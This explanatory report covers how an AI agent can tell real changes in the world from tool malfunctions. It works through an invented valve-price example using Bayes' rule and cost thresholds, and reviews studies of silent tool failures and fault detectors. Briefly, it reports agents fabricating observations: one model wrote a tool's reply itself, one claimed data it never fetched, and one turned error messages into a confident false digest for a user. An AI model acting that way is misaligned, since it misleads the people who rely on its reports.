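# Telling real change in the world apart from tool malfunction in what an AI agent observes

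## What a surprising tool result can mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are programs outside the model, such as a web search, a price lookup or a command that opens a file. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) describes a tool-calling agent as a system that selects a tool, supplies arguments to it and interprets what it returns. Interpretation gets hard when the tool returns a value the agent did not expect. The world may have changed, the data behind the tool may now mean something different, or the tool may be broken, and each cause calls for a different response. Attribution is deciding which cause produced the value.

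A tool call is a short structured message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a public standard for connecting models to outside programs, gives an example in which a model calls a tool named get_weather with one argument, the location New York. The result contains a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and a field that marks the call as free of error. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the call and passes the result back, so the model never contacts the weather service itself. A reading is one value or response that arrives this way.

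For most tasks, an agent has only its tool readings to go on. If it doubts a weather tool, it can't put a hand out of the window to check and can only make another tool call. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting without seeing the full state. At each step *t* there is a hidden state *s*ₜ, which includes what the user really wants, how every tool works internally and whether every service is healthy. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, made up of the prompt, the names and descriptions of the tools, and the outputs so far. The observation depends on the hidden state through a probability distribution O(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ). Very different hidden states can produce the same observation, so the agent may be unable to tell a real change from a tool malfunction.

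### One price, three causes

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A purchasing agent has looked up a certain valve for months, and the price has stayed near €40. Today the agent needs ten valves, and the price tool returns €400. The reply is in its usual format and contains no error message.

The price may really have gone up, say because the only foundry that cast the valve body has closed. In a real change like this, the reading is surprising because the thing it measures has changed. The agent should act on the new price, perhaps by looking for another supplier or asking whether the valve is still worth buying.

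Or the supplier may have started quoting prices per box of ten, while one valve still costs €40. This is a changed source, because the tool works as built but the data behind it now mean something different. The agent should divide the reading by ten and keep doing so, since the feed probably won't change back.

The price may instead be wrong because a decimal point moved somewhere between the supplier's database and the tool's reply. This is a malfunction, meaning the tool returns a value that is wrong by its own specification. The agent should discard the value and find the price some other way.

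The table follows the order for ten valves through each combination of cause and response, supposing that a rival supplier charges €60 a valve.

| What happened | Agent takes €400 as the price of one valve | Agent takes €400 as the price of a box of ten | Agent discards €400 and keeps €40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price rose | Correct | Orders one "box" and receives one valve | Expects a bill of €400 and gets one for €4,000 |
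| The feed now quotes boxes | Buys from the rival and overpays by €20 a valve | Correct | Orders ten units and receives a hundred valves, for €4,000 |
| A decimal point slipped | Buys from the rival and overpays by €20 a valve | Orders one "box" and receives one valve | Correct |

A less obvious mistake is to discard the reading when the feed has switched to pricing by the box. The agent's old figure of €40 a valve is still right, but its order comes out ten times too large because it doesn't know that a unit is now a box. Mistaking a slipped decimal point for a new pack size can also cause an error later. Once the tool recovers and returns €40, an agent that still divides by ten will record the valve's price as €4.

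Errors similar to both of these occur in real price data. The software library yfinance fetches share prices from Yahoo, and its documentation page *Price Repair* describes prices that are 100 times wrong because Yahoo has confused pounds with pence or dollars with cents. Sometimes the wrong prices are scattered at random, which looks like a malfunction, but they can also form a block because Yahoo switched the currency unit one day and kept the new one, which is a change in the source. The library tries to repair these errors, but its dividend repair can make the opposite mistake. When a dividend is very small, the software can mistake an ordinary fall in the share price for the effect of a dividend 100 times larger, and then "correct" a figure that was right. *Price Repair* describes the rate of such mistakes as tiny for daily prices but higher for longer intervals.

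### When the agent is at fault

In all of this the agent has asked the right question and held a reasonable expectation. It may have done neither.

Suppose the agent sent the article number of a much larger valve. The tool has returned a correct price for the wrong thing, and the remedy is to fix the argument and call again. With some tools, it is hard to tell whether the error is the agent's or the tool's. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports tests in which queries with slightly wrong filter names were sent to public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. On NCBI, a large collection of biomedical databases, a search for human records needs human[orgn] in the search term. A query that says organism=human instead gets a success code and the count for all organisms, as if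 there were no filter. In the example the paper uses to introduce the problem, the API's own documentation misnames the filter, so an agent can follow the instructions exactly and still send a bad request.

The expectation can also be wrong. An agent might have taken the €40 from an old catalogue, or from text its model was trained on years ago, while the valve has cost €400 since the spring before last. In that case, the price didn't change today, and the agent should replace its expected price with the tool's reading.

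### What a correct reading requires

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for sorting these cases, in which a tool's output is accurate if and only if the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool works correctly. For the valve, the input is the article number. The context is the information that the call and its interpretation depend on, including the tool's description. A changed source seems to fit best under context, because the lookup works but the description the agent relies on still reads "price per piece".

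The formal version uses distances. Write *o* for the output and *o*\* for the output a perfect call would have given. Write *i*, *c* and *t* for the input, the context and the tool, with a star again marking the ideal version of each. Then

d(*o*, *o*\*) < ε  if  d(*i*, *i*\*) < εᵢ  and  d(*c*, *c*\*) < ε꜀  and  d(*t*, *t*\*) < εₜ

where d measures how far apart two things are and each ε is a tolerance. The tolerances are there because only errors that damage the task matter. A valve price that is three cents out changes no decision. The formula keeps only the "if" half of the "if and only if" in the prose, and that is the safer half, since two errors can cancel. A wrong article number and a slipped decimal point could between them produce the right price.

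Sun and colleagues then name three steps for a model that has to cope with faulty tools:

- **Failure detection:** the model judges whether the output is wrong by more than the tolerance.
- **Fault assignment:** it works out which tool caused the error, and whether the source was the input, the context or the tool itself.
- **Recovery planning:** it chooses between refining, which means correcting the input or the context, and replacing, which means improving the tool or switching to a different one.

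Refining suits a wrong article number. It also suits the case of the boxes of ten, where the agent has to correct its idea of what the price covers. Replacing suits the slipped decimal point.

A real change has no place in this scheme, because nothing in the call has failed. The output is right and the expectation is wrong. The difference is easy to lose because the agent never sees *o*\*. All it can do is compare the output with what it expected, which we can call *e*. If d behaves like an ordinary distance, then

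d(*o*, *e*) ≤ d(*o*, *o*\*) + d(*o*\*, *e*)

The left side is the surprise, and the right side contains the error in the output and the error in the expectation. Either error can produce a surprise of a given size. For the valve, the surprise is €360. If the price has risen, the true price is €400, so the output is correct and the expectation is off by €360. If a decimal point has slipped, the true price is still €40 and the output is off by €360. If the listed price is for a box of ten, one valve still costs €40 and the output is again off by €360. Even an agent that knew the true price could not tell these last two causes apart by the size of the gap. It would need to know whether the €400 refers to one valve or a box of ten.

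In the experiment that Sun and colleagues ran with a broken calculator, ignoring the possibility that the model's expectation is out of date does little harm, because the correct answer to a sum never changes. If the model's own arithmetic disagrees with the calculator, one of them is wrong. But prices and files do change, and an agent that treats every disagreement as a tool failure will discard correct reports of those changes.

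### Announced errors and silent faults

Some tool failures produce an explicit error message, which an agent is unlikely to mistake for data such as a price. The Model Context Protocol has two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist, or that the server failed. A tool execution error is a result with its error flag set and a message that the model can use, such as one explaining that a departure date must be in the future. Zhou and colleagues inject familiar error messages in their tests: a timeout, "HTTP 429 Too Many Requests", "HTTP 401 Unauthorized" and "HTTP 500 Internal Server Error".

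An error message shows that something went wrong, but the agent may still have to find out what. Zheng and colleagues distinguish the symptom of a failed call from its source, and point out that an apparent runtime failure may result from corrupted arguments rather than from the environment in which the tool runs. Sun and colleagues suggest that explicit error signals can remove the need for all three of their steps, which seems too strong a claim for this reason.

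A silent fault is a malfunction or changed source whose result arrives in the expected format with no error message. Dip and colleagues, who found at least one such failure in 11 of 15 public research APIs, similarly define it as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, uses a broader definition, in which a failure is silent if the call appears to succeed, the information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and the agent or user gets no adequate notice of the limitation. A price per box with no mention of the box would meet all three conditions. The audit also describes "silent amplification", in which a fairly harmless gap at the tool level becomes a serious error once an agent treats partial output as complete evidence.

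Checking the format does not help much with any of this. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can declare an output schema that specifies the fields a result must contain and their types. A schema can require the price to be a number, but both 40 and 400 would pass. This is one reason the split matters in practice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of six models, found that the failures agents handle well are the ones that are explicitly signaled.

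*AgentRobustBench* has an appendix of failures it does not yet test, including three kinds of silent fault, each with public bug reports from agent software. A silent no-op is a call that returns success without changing anything. In one report, an agent made at least four identical clicks in a row. A stale resource is an old stored copy that the tool returns instead of the current state. A fabricated observation is supposed to be plausible but incorrect data returned by a tool, but the two bug reports for it describe faults of the agent, which replacing the tool would not fix. In one, the model ran past the point where it should have stopped and wrote the tool's response itself. In the other, the model claimed to have data without ever calling the tool.

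A better-documented case of a stale reading comes from *Cloud agents*, a bug report that a user of the coding tool Cursor posted on the company's forum in August 2026. In roughly the first 5 to 15 seconds of a session, the agent's file-reading tool returned real, well-formed files from the project's default version instead of the version on which the session had started. The user had started four code-review agents on the same change within nine seconds of each other. Two read the current version of their instruction file, while the other two read the previous version, which an update had replaced 38 minutes earlier. Nothing in the session marked it as old, and every later check showed the correct file, which made the fault very hard to trace. In a test session, the tool also reported "File not found" for a file that existed. Cursor's staff confirmed that they had not intended this behaviour,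 and later changed the tool so that it waits for the right version before it reads.

The old instructions gave the two agents no reason to be surprised. A stale price tool might not surprise the purchasing agent either. If the valve now costs €400 and the tool still returns last month's €40, the output matches what the agent expects, so it has no reason to start detection. Accepting a silent fault as fact is called missed drift. The opposite mistake, treating a correct reading as a tool fault, is a false alarm. If that reading reported a real change, the agent misses the change too.

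## Weighing the possible causes with probability

An agent that sees a €400 valve has to compare explanations, and Bayes' rule, a standard result of probability theory, gives a way to do it. The rule needs two numbers for each cause. The base rate is how often the cause occurs before anyone has seen this particular reading. The likelihood is how probable this reading would be if the cause were at work. For causes C₁, C₂ and so on, and a reading *x*,

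P(Cᵢ | *x*) = P(Cᵢ) · P(*x* | Cᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Cⱼ) · P(*x* | Cⱼ)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the cause given the reading. The sum on the right is the same for every cause and only makes the posteriors add up to one, so multiplying each base rate by its likelihood is enough to rank the causes. The formula assumes that the list of causes is complete and that only one of them is at work.

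### Two surprising prices

Suppose that in 1,000 readings of the price tool, 980 involve nothing unusual, 10 reflect a real change in the price, 2 reflect a changed source and 8 are malfunctions. These figures are invented. The likelihoods of a tenfold rise under each cause are invented too, but they are based on some reasoning about valves. Few real price rises are exactly tenfold, so we assume a likelihood of 1 in 500. A changed source could easily multiply the price by ten, because suppliers often sell in tens, so we assume 1 in 4. A malfunction might return zero, an empty field or some other product's price, and perhaps 1 in 20 moves the decimal point one place to the right.

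For €400, a real change scores 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002, a changed source 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005, and a malfunction 0.008 × 0.05 = 0.0004. The scores add up to 0.00092, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 2%, 54% and 43%.

Now suppose the tool had returned €48. A rise of 20% is an ordinary price increase, but the feed would also show exactly this rise if it began to include a 20% sales tax. Few malfunctions add a fifth to a price, and the usual small variations in the valve's price would almost never reach €48.

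| Cause | Base rate | Likelihood of €400 | Posterior for €400 | Likelihood of €48 | Posterior for €48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.98 | about 0 | about 0% | 0.0001 | 6% |
| Real change | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2% | 0.1 | 65% |
| Changed source | 0.002 | 0.25 | 54% | 0.2 | 26% |
| Malfunction | 0.008 | 0.05 | 43% | 0.005 | 3% |

On these figures, the agent would see €400 roughly once in 1,090 readings and €48 once in 650, so the two prices are about equally surprising. Yet €48 is probably a real price rise, while €400 almost certainly isn't. An agent that treated every surprising reading as a malfunction would be wrong about €48 in 97 cases out of 100.

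A changed source is the rarest cause in the table, and it still comes first for €400. The reason is easier to see when the rule compares just two causes, A and B:

P(A | *x*) / P(B | *x*) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(*x* | A) / P(*x* | B)]

A changed source is a quarter as common as a malfunction but five times as likely to produce €400, so after seeing €400 it is 1.25 times as likely (¼ × 5) to be the cause. A small difference in the value can change these odds a lot. If the value were €47 instead of €48, the tax explanation would be very unlikely, because adding 20% to €40 gives €48, while a price rise to €47 is about as believable as one to €48.

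The table leaves out the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the agent sends a wrong article number in 5 of every 1,000 readings, and 1 in 100 of the products it might look up by mistake costs €400. That cause scores 0.00005, more than twice the score of a real price rise. When a cause is missing from the list, Bayes' rule divides its probability among the others, and the result doesn't show that anything was left out.

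### What one reading cannot settle

If two causes predict a reading equally well, the likelihoods cancel and the agent is left with the base rates it started from. Further thought can still help if the agent remembers something relevant about the supplier, such as that it has switched to box prices before. Once the agent has used everything it knows, reconsidering the same number adds nothing, and it needs new evidence.

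Ordinary search tools often return empty results that could reflect either a real absence or a malfunction. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four nearly identical queries to a commercial people-search service. One query, for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size, found 28,417 records. Another used "vice_president" instead of "vp" and returned zero records, with a success code and no error. An agent that sees only the second result could conclude that no such people exist or that the service did not recognise the term. Either would almost certainly produce an empty list, so the agent cannot tell them apart from the list alone.

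Comparing calls shows whether an empty result reflects the world or a fault in the query. The 28,417 records show that the people exist. The other two queries expose a fault that is harder to notice, because the result isn't empty. When the researchers wrote the company size with a hyphen where the service expects a comma, they got 160,884 records, which looks like a valid answer. They got the same number when they left the company size out, so the service had evidently ignored it. Li and colleagues generalize this into a procedure with three calls: one without the filter, one with a valid value and one with the doubtful value.

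*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case in which the same ambiguity held up a diagnosis for weeks. A personal-assistant system had stopped backing up to an external disk. Wu tested six explanations, including the disk's format, its ownership settings and a loose connection, and the data contradicted each of them. The operating system was silently blocking some of the diagnostic programs as well. These programs returned empty output, which the diagnosis recorded as normal, so a blocked check looked the same as one that had found nothing. The operating system's own log of denied requests finally revealed the cause. By then, the backups had been failing for 60 days.

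An expected reading, such as the stale €40, can be just as uninformative. A working tool would also return €40 if the price hadn't moved, so the reading does little to rule out a stale copy.

New evidence enters the calculation by multiplication. Say the agent opens the supplier's product page and finds the words "box of 10". If it would expect those words 90% of the time after a switch to box prices and 2% of the time after a decimal slip, the odds go from 1.25 to 1 up to about 56 to 1. (This treats the page as independent of the price feed. If both draw on one faulty record, the page is worth less.)

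### How often tools fail

The base rates are the weak part of this approach because hardly anyone has measured them. Two published figures are easily mistaken for fault rates.

One comes from Wu's study, which covers the whole of the assistant system and not only its backups. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and used models from eight providers. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which it was failing while every automated indicator stayed green, and sorted them by mechanism:

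- In 8 incidents, someone had missed an operational step, or the diagnostic tool was itself blocked.
- In 5, the software swallowed an error or stripped out its cause before anyone could read it.
- In 4, the code assumed something about its surroundings that was false in production.
- In 4, the system turned bad input or a failed step into plausible false content.
- In 1, a quirk of the operating environment defeated correct code.

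In one case of false content, a program wrote its error messages into the channel meant for data, so a language model that was supposed to look for themes in the user's notes received lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The model mistook the malfunction for a real change in the world and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

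People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. This percentage can't give a failure rate, because Wu did not count the correct readings. It is also pushed upwards by selection, since faults that a test caught immediately never became silent incidents and so aren't among the 22. Failures that were still silent in June are missing too, and Wu grants that the operator may have been unusually attentive. Several incidents did not involve a tool reading. In one, a finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it.

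The study does report how long the faults lasted, which matters for base rates. The silences ran from 13 hours to 60 days. A fault that lasts 60 days spoils 60 daily readings, so the share of bad readings can be much larger than a count of incidents suggests.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) come closer to a rate per reading in *Outcome Monitors*. They used 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools to test a detector that learns each tool's normal results and flags departures. Over five runs, each scoring 6,860 responses that the detector had not learned from, it flagged 0.80%. This happens to match the malfunction rate assumed in the valve example, but it doesn't support that assumption.

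The same detector flags 1.39% of results in test workflows that contain no faults, so false alarms alone could account for every flag. About 62% of the flags were for an unexpected extra field, which is often harmless. Some flags did catch real errors inside responses marked as successful, but the tool may not always have been at fault. One published example is an error about an invalid airport identifier, which sounds like the result of a bad request.

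The true rate could also be higher than 0.80%. In a separate test with faults modelled on Wu's incidents, the detector caught 25 of 30 that broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of 27 where the corruption was inside plausible text. The recordings also left out responses that the collection did not mark as successful. If a tool had been wrong throughout, the detector would have learned to treat its errors as normal. Dip and colleagues found a silent failure in 11 of 15 research APIs, but this doesn't help estimate the rate either, because it is the share of APIs with at least one such failure, not the share of responses.

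### How often tools change without notice

The evidence on changes is somewhat better. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent identical requests to 59 tools over 77 days. The tools belonged to 16 servers, the programs that offer tools under the Model Context Protocol, and each server stayed at a fixed version.

After 24 hours, 12 tools returned something different. Six of them had varied no more than they did between back-to-back calls on the first day, which is normal variation. Three were weather tools, and the weather had changed. One recommends documentation for Amazon's cloud services, and the researchers traced its change to the service behind it but did not find the reason. The researchers' own measuring program caused the last two differences. None of the 12 was a confirmed tool malfunction. This is a tiny sample, but it is rare for anyone to assign a cause to each reading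 in a set of surprising ones.

Three more tools changed when the researchers had to reinstall the servers. The version numbers were the same, but the servers relied on a library whose version nobody had pinned, and the wording of some error messages changed. That brought the total to 7 of 59 tools. The documentation tool kept drifting, and by day 55 its answers were as far from the originals as the distance measure allows.

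Excluding the weather tools, there were 4 changes in about 4,500 tool-days, or roughly one per 1,100 daily readings. This is weak support for the valve example's assumption of one in 500, since three of the four changes came from reinstallation and affected only error messages.

Services that sell access to language models also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints for more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. No ground truth exists to confirm the changes, and two of the providers replied that they could not share details.

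Documentation is a poor guide to whether a tool's behavior has changed. *Identifying and Characterizing Silently-Evolved Methods in the Android API* (2022) examined 562 methods in Android's programming interface whose code had changed while their documentation had not. The meaning had changed in 363 of them (65%). Because the sample included only methods that had been updated, this is not the base rate for a method picked at random. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from agent tools. If an agent asks GitHub's server to create a code repository and supplies only a name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one.

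Two studies of the public registry, where developers list their servers, report very different rates of change, but they measured different things. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for any silent change across a server's published versions, leaving out servers with only one. It found that 40.6% had silently changed what they advertise, for instance by rewriting the description under the same name. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed all the listed servers for 30 days at a time and found that only 3.3% of descriptions changed in that period. Neither study could observe what the tools do, because the registry does not record it, so a new description may just be a better account of the same tool.

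Bharti's more useful finding is that changes are concentrated in certain servers. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes to registry entries. A server whose description had changed before had a 13.8% chance of changing it again in the next period, compared with 2.8% for other servers. An agent with a record of a tool's past behaviour can therefore estimate the chance of a change more accurately than if it used one average rate for all tools.

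### Working with rough numbers

A fair objection is that no agent has the probabilities in the valve table. Engineers faced the same problem with sensor networks. In *Hypothesis Testing and Decision Theoretic Approach for Fault Detection*, Nandi, Nayak and colleagues (2012) consider a base station that receives reports from nine sensors in a three-by-three grid and must decide whether an event has occurred in the middle square. Any sensor may miss the event or report one that never happened. Experiments can measure these error rates beforehand, but the researchers say that the base rate of the event can't be estimated. If it happens to be known, they use Bayes' rule. Otherwise they use a Neyman–Pearson test, which needs only the likelihoods. It caps the rate of one kind of error and makes the other as rare as possible.

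An agent could use that approach to get a decision rule with a known error rate, but the rule wouldn't give the probability that the price really rose. The agent would also still need the likelihoods, which are usually guesses for a price feed.

Measurements can sometimes replace the guesses. Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered values to services from 27 vendors. When the tool's schema stated the permitted values in a form that a program can check, a bad value produced an explicit error in all 111 cases. When only the prose description stated them, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. An empty result is therefore more trustworthy when the schema lists the permitted values, at least if something checks requests against the schema, as the gateway in this experiment did.

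For the rest, rough ratios are often enough, and the agent can work out how inaccurate they can be before the conclusion changes. For the valve example, the table shows how much more probable one cause is than another, and what single change to the inputs would make the two equally probable.

| Reading | Comparison | Lead | What would produce a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | Changed source over malfunction | 1.25 to 1 | Malfunctions in 1% of readings, not 0.8% |
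| €400 | Changed source over real change | 25 to 1 | Real changes in 25% of readings, not 1% |
| €48 | Real change over changed source | 2.5 to 1 | Changed sources in 0.5% of readings, not 0.2% |
| €48 | Real change over nothing unusual | 10 to 1 | Ordinary variation reaching €48 about once in 1,000 readings, not once in 10,000 |
| €48 | Real change over malfunction | 25 to 1 | Malfunctions in 20% of readings, not 0.8% |

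Each comparison rests on four numbers, two base rates and two likelihoods. If each is wrong by a factor of two in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead shrinks by a factor of 16. An explanation with a lead of 25 to 1 would still be ahead, but those with the smaller leads would not. So when the agent sees a price of €400, it can be fairly confident that the valve has not really become ten times more expensive, even if its estimates are poor. It should not choose between a box of ten and a misplaced decimal point, because a slight change in one estimate would reverse which is more likely.

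The base rates also shift predictably with the time since the last reading. Suppose the agent last checked the valve ten times as long ago as usual. Real changes and changed sources have had ten times as long to occur, while a momentary decimal slip is no more likely than before. With base rates of 10%, 2% and 0.8%, the posteriors for €400 become 4% for a real change, 89% for a changed source and 7% for a malfunction. Multiplying by ten probably overstates the effect, because changes cluster. Bharti compounded the daily rate of change in registry entries over 30 days and got 36% of servers, but only 12% had changed. Even if the first two base rates rise only threefold, a changed source is almost four times as likely as a malfunction.

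## False alarms against missed drift

Even if a €400 price for a valve is probably an error, the agent may be wrong to ignore it. That depends on how much harm ignoring a real price would do, compared with acting on a false one.

### What each mistake costs

If we set aside the box of ten for now, a reading of €400 means either a real rise or a slipped decimal point. If the price has really risen and the agent blames the tool, it orders ten valves at €400 each, wasting €3,400 because the rival supplier would have sent ten for €600. The overspend also holds up other purchases, which adds €1,600 and brings the cost of the false alarm to €5,000. If the decimal point has slipped and the agent believes the reading, it buys from the rival and overpays by €200. Setting up the new account takes perhaps €100 of someone's time, so the missed drift costs €300 in total.

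Let *p* be the probability that the price has really risen. Blaming the tool then has an expected cost of 5,000*p*, and believing the reading has an expected cost of 300(1 − *p*). Blaming the tool is cheaper when

5,000*p* < 300(1 − *p*),  which means  *p* < 300 / 5,300 ≈ 5.7%

For other costs, the threshold is the cost of missed drift divided by the sum of both costs. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%, and the agent should go with the more likely cause. Here a false alarm costs almost 17 times as much as missed drift, so the threshold is about 6%, and the agent should act on the new price unless it is more than 94% sure the price is wrong.

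If these are the only two possible causes, the base rates and likelihoods assumed earlier give a 4.8% probability that the rise is real. The agent should blame the tool, but the margin is small: the expected cost is €238 for blaming the tool and €286 for believing the reading. If real changes made up slightly more than 1.2% of readings instead of 1%, the agent should believe the reading. It should also believe the reading if it had not checked the price for so long that the base rate of real changes had tripled, which would raise the probability of a real rise to 13%.

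The harm from a wrong judgment depends on the reading as well as on the tool. At €48 the usual supplier is still cheaper than the rival at €60, so the agent places the same order whether or not it believes the price has risen. The worst that can happen is a bill €80 higher than expected, so the agent has little reason to find out whether the rise is real.

Nandi and colleagues similarly assign losses to the two errors in their sensor network, and treat an overlooked event as the more serious one. They found that the Bayes test becomes unusable when the loss is large and the sensors detect poorly. Presumably no report from such weak sensors can outweigh the loss, so the base station would make the same decision whatever they sent. The valve agent could face the same problem. If a false alarm cost €50,000, the threshold would fall to 0.6%, and the agent would have to act on every €400 reading.

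### Why moving the threshold is not enough

Suppose the agent combines its evidence about a surprising reading into one score, which is higher the more the reading looks like a fault. Scores for each cause follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for real changes and on 2 for faults. The agent blames the tool whenever the score is above a cut-off.

| Evidence | Cut-off | Real changes treated as faults | Faults accepted as fact |
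|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| One score | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| One score | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| Average of four independent scores | 1 | 2% | 2% |

When the agent moves the cut-off from 1 to 2, it starts to believe every reading that scores in between. It is now right about the real changes among them and wrong about the faults. Real changes and faults both occur all along the scale, so every move of the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

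Averaging four independent scores narrows both curves, so they overlap less. Nandi and colleagues similarly found that both errors became rarer as the sensors' probability of detecting an event rose. If the agent calls a price tool four times and gets the same stored copy each time, it still has only one independent score.

### Rain at the turtle nests

In 2007, researchers placed sensors at three Eastern box turtle nests in a wetland sanctuary in Maryland. Incubation temperature determines the turtles' sex, and in the laboratory a difference of two degrees can decide it, but nobody had observed conditions inside wild nests. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) used the data to test whether common fault detectors would discard readings of real events, in this case rain.

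They looked at soil moisture and at the temperature inside the box that held each sensor's electronics. The sensors took a reading every ten minutes for about five months. A weather station roughly 700 metres away recorded 21 major rain events during that period, lasting 158 hours in total, which gave the researchers an independent record of when the world had changed. They had no such record of faults, so they set up the detectors on one month of data that they had cleaned by hand and injected faults into the rest. They exaggerated isolated readings, which made up 1.5% of the data, by 10% to 50% for moisture and by 50% to 200% for temperature. They also added random noise to long runs of readings, which made up another 6.5%.

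They tried three ways of finding the faults:

- **The jump rule** labels a reading as a fault if it differs from the previous one by more than a fixed amount.
- **The variation rule** measures how much the readings vary over six hours. If they vary much more or much less than they did in the training data, it labels the whole six hours as faulty.
- **The neighbour estimate** predicts each sensor's reading from the readings of other sensors, using a straight-line formula. It labels a reading as a fault if the prediction is too far off for enough of the neighbours, where "too far" means a bigger error than 95% of those in training.

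The researchers report that these techniques labelled up to about 45% of the rain readings as faults. The jump rule had trouble with soil moisture, which jumps when rain reaches the sensor. Many of the mistakes fell in the first half-hour of rain, and a considerable share still did even when the researchers allowed larger jumps. The jump rule worked well on box temperature, which doesn't jump like this when rain starts.

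The trade-off between false alarms and missed faults is clearest with the variation rule. Soil moisture hardly varies in dry weather, so the rule's accepted range has to be very wide before it stops flagging rain as a fault, and by then it misses most of the injected faults. For box temperature, widening the range sharply reduced the mislabelling of rain but tripled the share of faults missed.

The neighbour estimate adds new evidence and should do better, since rain falls on all the sensors while a fault usually affects only one.

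| Quantity | Rain readings labelled as faults | Injected faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Box temperature | 0.3% | 77.2% |

For soil moisture, this is barely better than guessing at random on each rain reading. The researchers attribute this to differences in the soil from place to place. During one shower, the readings from two sensors moved together while the third reacted much less. A neighbouring sensor is useful evidence only if it responds to events in the same way. For box temperature, the method almost never mistook rain for a fault, but it missed more than three quarters of the faults.

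The start of a shower is hard to classify because rain and a fault differ mainly in what happens next. Soil dries gradually after rain, whereas the next reading after a brief fault is back to normal. A detector that must classify the first high reading immediately has to do so before either has happened, when it has the least evidence. The €400 valve is hard to classify on its first day for the same reason. Gupchup and colleagues recommend storing suspicious readings until there are enough to compare with the usual course of a shower. This also allows for sensors that register the same rain at different times.

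The study covered one site with fairly simple detectors, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to price tools. A moisture reading only 10% too high is hard to catch, which may have inflated the share of misses. Some of the flagged rain readings may also have been real sensor faults, since nobody knew which original readings were correct. The researchers' main request, that every fault detector be tested on data containing real events, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

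### When faults are rare

Another difficulty is that most readings are fine. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector catches 79.6% of injected silent faults and flags 1.39% of fault-free results. An earlier version that checked only the tool's schema caught 55% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 18%.

Take 10,000 readings of which 1%, or 100, are faulty. The learned detector catches about 80 of them. It also flags 1.39% of the 9,900 correct readings, which makes 138 false alarms. So of its 218 alarms, only 37% are right. The schema-only detector catches 55 faults and raises 1,782 false alarms, and about 3% of its alarms are right. In general, if a fraction π of readings is faulty, the detector catches a fraction *r* of the faults and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

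P(fault | alarm) = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

| Share of readings that are faulty | Correct alarms, learned detector | Correct alarms, schema-only detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 37% | 3% |
| 10% | 86% | 25% |

Half of the learned detector's alarms are right when about 1.7% of readings are faulty. The schema-only detector reaches that level only when about 25% are faulty. At a fault rate of 1%, catching more faults helps little. Even if the learned detector caught all of them, only 42% of its alarms would be right. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 89%.

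Overall accuracy hides all of this, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of the readings. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a similar problem in monitors that identify the step at which an agent's run went wrong. Always blaming the final step, without reading the run, is right in 67% to 96% of cases. On failures where the researchers could confirm the decisive step by replaying the run, the same rule did little better than chance. They also found that precision, the share of alarms that are right, stays low when failures are rare, and they recommend using such monitors to choose which runs people should review first.

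The 1.39% false-alarm rate also comes from benchmark workflows much like those the detector learned from, so it is weak evidence of how often false alarms occur when the world is changing. For example, if the detector has learned that an order is always "pending", "shipped" or "cancelled", and the shop introduces "returned", the detector may flag the new status as an error even though the status is correct.

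Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 readings are faulty and another 100 report real changes. Suppose also that the detector flags 1.39% of the 9,800 unchanged readings, which is its measured rate, and 45% of the real changes, as happened with the rain. Nobody has measured the second rate for this detector, so the combination is only an illustration. The detector then raises 136 false alarms on unchanged readings and 45 on real changes. Together these are 1.8% of all correct readings, so the overall false-alarm rate looks harmless.

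If the agent instead discards every flagged price and keeps the previous one, the 136 alarms on unchanged prices cost nothing, because the previous price still holds. But the 45 missed price changes cost €5,000 each, or €225,000 in total. The detector saves only €24,000, at €300 for each of the 80 faults it catches, so the agent would be far better off without it. At these costs, discarding flagged prices saves money only if the detector flags fewer than about 5% of real changes.

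A detector that only warns the agent is safer, but its value still depends on how common faults are. By Panthi and Abdelfattah's best estimates, their warnings do no net harm at any fault rate. But at the unfavourable end of their uncertainty intervals, the warnings help on balance only if at least about 32% of workflows contain a fault.

### Adding up small surprises

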